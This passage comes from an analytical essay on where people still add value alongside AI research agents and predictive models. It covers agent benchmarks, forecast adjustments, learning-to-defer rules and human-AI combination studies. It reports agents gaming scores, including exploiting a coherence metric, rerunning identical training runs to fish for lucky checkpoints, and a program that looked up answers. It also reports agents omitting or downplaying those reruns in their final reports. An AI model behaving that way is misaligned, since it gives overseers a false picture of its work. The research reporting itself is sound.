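In Chen and colleagues' study, people still chose the behaviours and validated the benchmarks. This mattered because agents that optimised only one benchmark found methods that did not generalise. A person who selects several different measures before the search begins may therefore contribute more than one who suggests how to improve scores on them.

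### Twelve weeks at Amazon

In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Amazon describe a similar division of labour in a commercial project. They spent twelve weeks on two book recommendation systems, and their agents ran more than 220 experiments. They used a method from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a language model repeatedly edits a training script and keeps the changes that improve a score.

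One system represents each book as a list of 128 numbers, so that books bought by the same customers have similar lists. Its score was how often a customer's next purchase was among the six books most similar to an earlier purchase. Engineers had spent four weeks building a version that scored 3.79%. An agent that could change only the settings and the network's design reached 3.73%, and one that could rewrite the whole script reached 4.17%. After the team added a second agent to repair code before it ran, the score rose to 5.48% and then stalled.

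The team had also set up a third agent, the critic, to step in when results stopped improving. It advised the first agent to stop adjusting the model and build better inputs from the books that customers buy together. The score rose to 5.98% within three experiments and later to 6.90%. The 6.90% was the best result from 11 test dates, and the average was 6.18%, still 1.63 times the engineers' result. Chandran and colleagues credit the critic with the new direction, although they ran no parallel experiment without it. If they are right, an agent rather than a person made the diagnosis that helped.

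The other system sorts books into groups and subgroups for browsing. Its main measure was coherence, the similarity of the books within a group. The agent raised coherence by splitting the books into ever smaller groups, until many of the deeper ones contained a single book and the groups were useless to a customer. The team had to limit the splitting and add measures of genre and group size. In more than 150 experiments, the agent never reached the targets for all three measures together. A person then designed a step outside the model to deal with the conflict.

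Chandran and colleagues write that the agent "never questions whether it is the right metric". By design, the agent couldn't change the metric, but it could have warned the team about the single-book groups. A more skilful agent might do so. But skill alone doesn't determine how much coherence to give up for larger groups, because that depends on what the company wants for its customers.

A researcher's strategic decisions had mixed results. The agent's first round of experiments raised coherence from 0.348 to 0.691. The researcher then had the agent describe books only by their content, and coherence fell to 0.633, partly because the new genre measure stopped the agent from splitting the groups as before. When the researcher combined content with customer behaviour, coherence rose to 0.735, the best result of the project.

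An agent also found an important problem that nobody had asked about. The engineers' version of the first system covered only the 17% of books that had sold together with another book. The agent noticed the gap while working on something else and wrote a method that used text to cover the rest. It could do this because its instructions included statistics about the data. Chandran and colleagues point out that without those statistics, it would have kept improving recommendations for the 17%.

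The agents also wasted effort. One repeated an unsuccessful training setting at least six times despite an explicit instruction not to. Another had 11 experiments in a row fail because the scoring program ran out of time, until a person stepped in. These are failures of skill that better software could prevent. No one yet knows whether the improvements helped customers, because both systems had been tested only on past data and trials with real customers were under way.

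### Judging ideas without a score

Someone has to decide which ideas are worth trying before any experiment produces a score. Several tests have examined the ability to make this choice in AI research. None concerns an ordinary prediction problem, but an analyst makes a similar choice when she decides which feature is worth a week's work.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked language models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, and scored the choices against the preferences of experienced researchers. In August 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. The margin of error for each model is about ten points, so Fable 5's score is barely distinguishable from guessing. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among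 the best models on general tests of agents.

Agreement among the researchers was only 53% before they discussed the proposals in pairs. Baig and colleagues raised it by keeping only judgements that people still felt strongly about after the discussion, and by dropping pairs whose scores differed by less than two points out of five. The test therefore covers the comparisons on which people are most likely to agree. It also measures agreement with researchers' opinions, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked.

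*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with what human research communities went on to publish. The agents were better at finding the directions a community pursued than at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing their source gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas appeared in no human paper, so the agents' unusual ideas were mostly weak. This check matters because comparing proposals with published work could penalise an original idea for being unusual.

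METR's November tests included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### A society of 936 research agents

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a project led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall that produced the largest comparison of agents' research with people's. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models. People supplied the topics, budgets and equipment, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

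The agents were good at checking one another's work when they could run the code. An agent editing their journal read the programs behind three submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answers it was supposed to compute. Agents that read only the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

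They were also poor at interpreting results. Of 552 summaries that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. A clinic that tests reminders on 50 patients could make the same mistake, because a trial that small could easily miss a useful improvement.

On the agents' most popular subject, how models can keep learning without forgetting, 20% of their 125 main studies introduced a new method, problem, measure or phenomenon, compared with 90% of 166 human papers. The comparison favours people because major conferences had selected the human papers but not the agents' studies. Compared with ordinary human preprints, the agents' studies scored only 0.39 points out of ten lower for novelty, and 2.01 higher for experimental rigour. However, two AI models gave these ratings, and AI models are questionable judges of novelty if they are as weak at assessing proposals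 as TASTE suggests.

### A new idea with a measurable score

Agents do not always succeed, even when their work can be scored. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports the first results of InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents must invent a technique for training language models that matches a recent human invention they have never seen. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and a strong existing method to improve on, and had no internet access.

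Sol's method achieved at most 35% of the human technique's improvement, and it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Sol also appeared to reuse known techniques. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both agents repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest scores. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its final report, and Sol left its reruns out. In Chen and colleagues' study, an AI monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating, 26 of them for rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. Such reruns are another reason to withhold some tests from the agent.

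Newer models had probably encountered the human technique in training but still did not match it. This suggests they had difficulty making the idea work, not just thinking of it. InnovationEval has so far used only one invention, which had already succeeded, and many human projects would also fall short of it.

### Whether people will still be needed

The case for lasting human involvement is strongest for facts and decisions that are missing from the files, because a better model given the same files would still lack them. Such a gap can remain hidden even when a company has supplied a measure of success. In the Amazon project, the team knew that it wanted useful groups of books, but discovered that coherence was an inadequate measure only after an agent had exploited it. Someone may therefore have to reconsider the goal while the work is under way.

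This argument explains the AgentDS results poorly. The organisers had fixed the goals and documented the data, so the agents' weakness came mainly from limits in skill and time, and those limits may not last. It also does not explain why people should supply research ideas, since the researchers' ideas gave Chen and colleagues' agents no advantage. The argument supports a continuing role for the manager and the receptionist more than for the analyst.

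The argument that the gap is temporary rests on the speed of progress. The AgentDS score of single programs written by language models more than doubled between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5. At Amazon, software did some of the diagnosis that people might otherwise have done. AI may also be speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report estimating that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. If progress continues at this pace, agents could soon construct features and diagnose failures as well as a good analyst.

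The TASTE results fit this view less well, since Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance there despite their strength on other tests. One explanation is that developers can train models most easily where software can check the answers. Epoch AI found that AI progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that the speedup may not extend to work that is harder to verify. But this does not explain InnovationEval, where the agents had a clear score and still made little progress. Perhaps a score helps less when a good solution requires an unfamiliar idea than when many small improvements lead to it.

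Real projects may also be harder than the benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time inside AI companies with estimates based on METR's tests. The estimates are 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Missing information could explain part of the difference, since staff may never have written down some instructions and background knowledge. Models may also lack skills that the benchmarks don't test, such as changing a plan that isn't working, which Fei and colleagues list as a common weakness of research agents.

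An experiment could distinguish these explanations by running the same agent on the same projects with equal time and computing power. The agent would work alone in some runs and in others receive written facts about the data, a manager's decisions about the goal, or an analyst's ideas and diagnoses. If the written facts and decisions closed most of the gap, companies would need people who know the business but could leave the modelling to the agent. If only the analyst's help closed it, repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would show whether the analyst's advantage was disappearing.

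## Human judgement on individual predictions

Once a model is in use, a person can check its predictions one at a time and change those that look wrong. At the clinic, the model might predict that a patient will attend tomorrow, even though his sister has just phoned to say he is in hospital. The model has no input for phone calls, so the receptionist should override the prediction.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of such a case in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. According to a statistical table, a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will put his chance of going close to zero. Researchers still use "broken leg" for a decisive fact that a formula lacks. Software can sometimes be given such facts. If a language model had the clinic's phone notes, it could take the sister's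 call into account too.

### Why formulas usually match or beat experts

Meehl nevertheless concluded that statistical rules predict at least as well as experts overall. He limited this claim to questions with a few possible outcomes, where the expert and the rule receive the same data. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes two later reviews that reached much the same result:

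| Review | Predictions compared | Formula better | About equal | Expert better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues, 2000 | 136 | 46% | 48% | Under 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006 | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |

Recht argues that this follows almost by definition from scoring predictions on average. Suppose 100 patients have identical inputs and 30 of them will miss their appointments. A rule that predicts attendance for all 100 is right 70 times. A receptionist with the same inputs cannot tell the patients apart, so each time she predicts an absence she is more likely to be wrong than right. More generally, let $q_x$ be the share of people with inputs $x$ who have the outcome, and $S(p,y)$ the penalty for predicting $p$ when the outcome is $y$. The average penalty for these people is

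$$q_x\,S(p,1)+(1-q_x)\,S(p,0),$$

so the best prediction depends only on $q_x$, and a table of past rates is a good way to estimate it.

This reasoning applies to the best possible rule, but a rule in actual use may be worse. It also assumes that the expert knows nothing beyond $x$ and that past rates still hold. The expert does know more in the broken-leg case, and a distribution shift changes the rates. Recht notes that statistical rules often become less accurate as populations change, and that some medical risk scores stay the same for decades. But if outcomes become completely unlike past experience, the expert has no basis for a prediction either.

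### Overriding too often

People who look for exceptions to a model's predictions tend to find too many. Suppose the clinic's model is wrong on 20 of 100 appointments. The receptionist overrides five predictions because of phone calls and is right on four of them, which cuts the errors to 17. She then overrides another 20 on a hunch. The model was wrong on six of those and right on 14, so the errors rise to 25. Overriding a yes-or-no prediction is likely to reduce errors only if the prediction is more likely wrong than right.

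Sales forecasting provides a large test, because many companies let planners adjust the forecasts that software produces. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual demand. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often did harm. An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives figures for those three companies, all manufacturers:

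| Direction of adjustment | Forecasts | Average error before | Average error after | Right direction, smaller adjustments | Right direction, larger adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 63% | 79% |
| Up | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 55% | 74% |

The rise in the second row comes from some very bad upward adjustments, since the median error there fell slightly, from 20.2% to 17.6%. Across all adjusted forecasts, the average error fell by 3.6 percentage points. It would have fallen by about nine points if the companies had cancelled every upward adjustment.

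Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, attribute the bad upward adjustments mainly to optimism. They suggest that large adjustments did better because a planner needs a good reason to risk one, such as reliable news of an important event. Many small adjustments had no such basis, and planners readily found explanations for random movements in sales.

At the fourth company, a retailer, planners' upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But the company had not defined "forecast", and Fildes and Goodwin found that its planners were often estimating how much stock they would need to almost never run out, rather than the most likely demand.

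A newer analysis, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), is less favourable to planners. It combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. There was little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. A statistical correction for their biases improved the adjusted forecasts.

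### Experiments with people and AI together

Laboratory experiments allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can test people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 such experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured the differences between groups' average performance in standard deviations.

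| Performance of people with AI, compared with | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI therefore helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In the same experiment, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and people with the AI 90%. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to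 trust the AI.

The better of the two is a demanding comparison because the researchers used the results to identify it. A clinic whose patients have just changed may not know whether its model or its nurse is now more accurate.

In October 2026, the same team published a larger review that AI agents update as new studies appear. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also covered AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI. The review covers only generative AI, so it extends the earlier finding to tools such as chatbots but doesn't retest it for simple predictive models like the clinic's. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the task, although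 the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

### Rules for referring cases to a person

One way to divide the work is for software to decide which cases a person sees. Deferral means passing a case from the model to a person. Chow's rule, named after the computer scientist C. K. Chow, covers the simplest situation, in which the person is always right. Suppose a wrong prediction costs 1 and a referral costs $c$. If the model gives its most likely answer a probability of $p$, keeping the case has an expected cost of $1-p$. Referring it is cheaper when $1-p>c$, or

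$$p<1-c.$$

In the earlier flu example, the model predicts flu with 82% probability for patients with a fever and no flu with 89% probability for the others. If a nurse's time costs 5% as much as a misdiagnosis, the threshold is 95%, and the nurse should see everyone because both probabilities are below it.

Real nurses make mistakes. If the nurse is wrong about patients like this one with probability $e(x)$, a referral costs $c+e(x)$, and the rule becomes

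$$p<1-c-e(x).$$

If the nurse's error rate is 10%, the threshold falls to 0.85. She should now see only the patients with a fever, because her expected cost is 0.15, while the model's is 0.18 for these patients and 0.11 for the others. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses a more general form, in which every referral incurs a fee $\beta$, plus a cost $\alpha$ if the expert is wrong.

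The clinic doesn't know $e(x)$, which may differ from patient to patient, but it may have records of the nurse's past diagnoses. Learning to defer uses such records to train the model and the referral rule together, so that training can focus on the cases the model will keep. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), David Madras and colleagues proposed an early version that takes into account the accuracy of both the model and the person.

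Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag gave the approach a firmer mathematical basis in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). Their method treats "refer" as an extra answer that the model can give. In its basic form, for a case with the true label $y$ and the expert's answer $m$, the training loss is

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log p_\theta(\text{refer}\mid x).$$

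The first term rewards the model for predicting the right label, and the second rewards it for referring the case only when the expert was right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the probability the model gives each answer becomes proportional to how often that answer would be correct. Suppose a certain kind of patient has flu 70% of the time and the nurse diagnoses 80% of these patients correctly. The weights for "flu", "no flu" and "refer" are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, which become probabilities of 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44 when scaled to add up to 1. The model refers the patient, which is the right choice if the only goal is a correct diagnosis.

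Researchers have since made the setting more realistic. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites work from 2025 on missing expert answers and on controlling how many cases each expert receives, and work from 2026 on referring a case to several experts. Other methods from 2026 address change over time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) handles cases that arrive one at a time and experts who vary, and a related method handles time series whose behaviour changes. Learning from new cases requires their outcomes, so a lender that waits two years for repayments would still have to rely on old outcomes.

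### How a shift misleads a referral rule

A referral rule relies on two estimates from old data, the model's confidence and the person's error rate. A shift can make both wrong. Suppose the second virus from the flu example arrives, so that 62% of the patients without flu have a fever. The nurse has never seen the virus and usually takes it for flu, so her error rate on patients with a fever rises from 10% to 40%. On the others it stays at 10%. Including the 0.05 for her time, the expected costs are:

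| Patients | Model, old records | Nurse, old records | Rule's choice | Model now | Nurse now | Cheaper choice now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0.18 | 0.15 | Refer | 0.41 | 0.45 | Keep |
| No fever | 0.11 | 0.15 | Keep | 0.21 | 0.15 | Refer |

The rule made the cheaper choice for every patient last year and now makes the more expensive one. The model's confidence hasn't changed, because it depends only on whether a patient has a fever. If the virus caused a rash that the nurse recognised, her error rate might instead have fallen, and the clinic should then refer more patients than before. The clinic can't tell from the old records which of these has happened. It could find out by running laboratory tests on some new patients and recording what the model and the nurse each concluded about them.

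### People facing unfamiliar cases

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested whether people help more when cases differ from the training data. They pointed out that most earlier experiments had split one dataset at random into training and test sets, which favors the AI.

Two of their tasks concerned American defendants. The models learned from people aged about 25 and over, and the unfamiliar cases were younger. In the third task, the model learned to identify professions from online biographies, and the unfamiliar biographies were shorter. For each task, 1,296 online workers judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases, with different kinds of AI help or none. The accuracy of people and AI working alone was:

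| Task | AI, familiar | People, familiar | AI, unfamiliar | People, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the terms of pretrial release | 68.4% | 60.9% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending within two years | 65.5% | 60.0% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 63.5% | 76.6% | 68.4% |

On familiar cases, people with AI help did worse than the AI alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases the gap was smaller, but people with AI help never did significantly better than the AI.

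In the two tasks about defendants, the gap narrowed because the AI became less accurate. People working alone also became less accurate, scoring only a few points above the 50% expected from guessing. They saw the same seven facts about each defendant as the model did, so they had little chance to notice a decisive fact that it lacked. They agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often on unfamiliar defendants than on familiar ones, which suggests some useful caution. Judges might do better than online workers. Liu and colleagues also chose the age limits to make the AI's accuracy fall as much as possible, which gave people a favourable opportunity to improve on its predictions.

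### Call screeners who saw the wrong scores

People did much better in a real setting where they had other information. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the county's records. A technical fault made the software read some inputs as zero, so the score was sometimes wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the software was introduced.

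The staff did use the scores. The share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%, but they investigated more of the high-risk reports and fewer of the others. They also corrected many errors. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Among reports that should have had the highest risk label, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

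Staff were less successful with scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. There, the software labelled some reports as mandatory to investigate, and they needed a supervisor's approval to close one. They investigated 66% of all reports with this label and 57% of those that had received it by mistake.

Investigation results also suggest that the staff were right to distrust the low scores. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those with underestimated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. No such results exist for reports that the staff closed.

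De-Arteaga and colleagues name several likely reasons for this success. The staff heard the call, could look up the correct records, had time to do so, and had learned the job before the software arrived. Staff who start with the software might not do as well. The study also concerns miscalculated scores, not a distribution shift. When a fault turned a family's long history into a zero, staff could still read the history on file, but no such record exists for a new virus.

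### When a human check works

These findings bear on a common argument for keeping people involved:

1. After a shift, the model makes more errors.
2. The person notices which predictions are wrong.
3. The person knows a better answer.
4. The person acts on it.
5. Therefore, a person who checks the predictions will reduce the errors.

Models often get worse after a shift, but not always. In the flu example, an outbreak alone lowered the model's error rate from 15% to 12%.

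A short calculation shows how much depends on the other premises. Let $r$ be the model's error rate, $h$ the share of its errors that the person corrects, and $a$ the share of its correct predictions that the person spoils. The error rate after checking is

$$r(1-h)+(1-r)a.$$

Suppose the person corrects half of the model's errors and spoils 10% of its correct predictions. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the error rate to 14%. If a shift makes the model wrong 40% of the time, the same checking lowers the error rate to 26%. Checks that do harm in normal conditions may therefore help after a shift, provided that the person still corrects and spoils predictions at about the same rates. Those rates do not stay the same for the nurse who mistakes the new virus for flu.

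To notice errors, people need information that the model lacks or has received incorrectly. The hotline staff had such information, but the online workers who judged defendants had almost none. Someone who notices that a yes-or-no prediction is wrong also knows the right answer, but correcting a sales forecast requires a new number. At the start of the Covid-19 lockdowns, the clinic manager had no such number for video calls.

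Feedback can teach people which of their corrections work, but only if they use it. The manufacturers' planners learned the true demand every month. After an adjustment in the wrong direction, their next one was also in the wrong direction 33% of the time, about the same as their overall rate of 32%. Fildes and Goodwin report that none of the companies kept effective records of why planners had made each adjustment.

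People may also fail to act on what they could have noticed. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe two opposite tendencies found in earlier research. Automation bias leads people to follow a tool despite evidence that it is wrong, and time pressure can make this worse. Algorithm aversion leads them to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than they are. A large number of cases can also leave little time for each judgement. The retailer's four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts a week and adjusted about 8% of them, or roughly 500 each. Even if they had done nothing else in a 40-hour week, they would have had less than five minutes for each adjustment.

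Checking predictions one at a time suits a broken leg better than a distribution shift, because a broken leg changes one prediction and a shift may change hundreds. A receptionist who hears about a bus strike should ask the manager to suspend or correct the model instead of overriding every bus passenger's prediction. But she may not have heard about the strike, and a single absence looks much like any other. The clinic could track how often she overrides the model. If she normally changes five predictions a day and one day changes 30, the manager has a reason to investigate before the outcomes are known.

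Meehl proposed testing experts who claimed to see exceptions by counting how often they were right. The clinic can do this by recording the model's prediction beside each override. If the receptionist is right in 60 of 100 overrides, she has removed a net 20 errors, and if she is right in 40, she has added a net 20. After a shift, the clinic has to start a new count because her earlier record measures how well she corrected the model under the old conditions.
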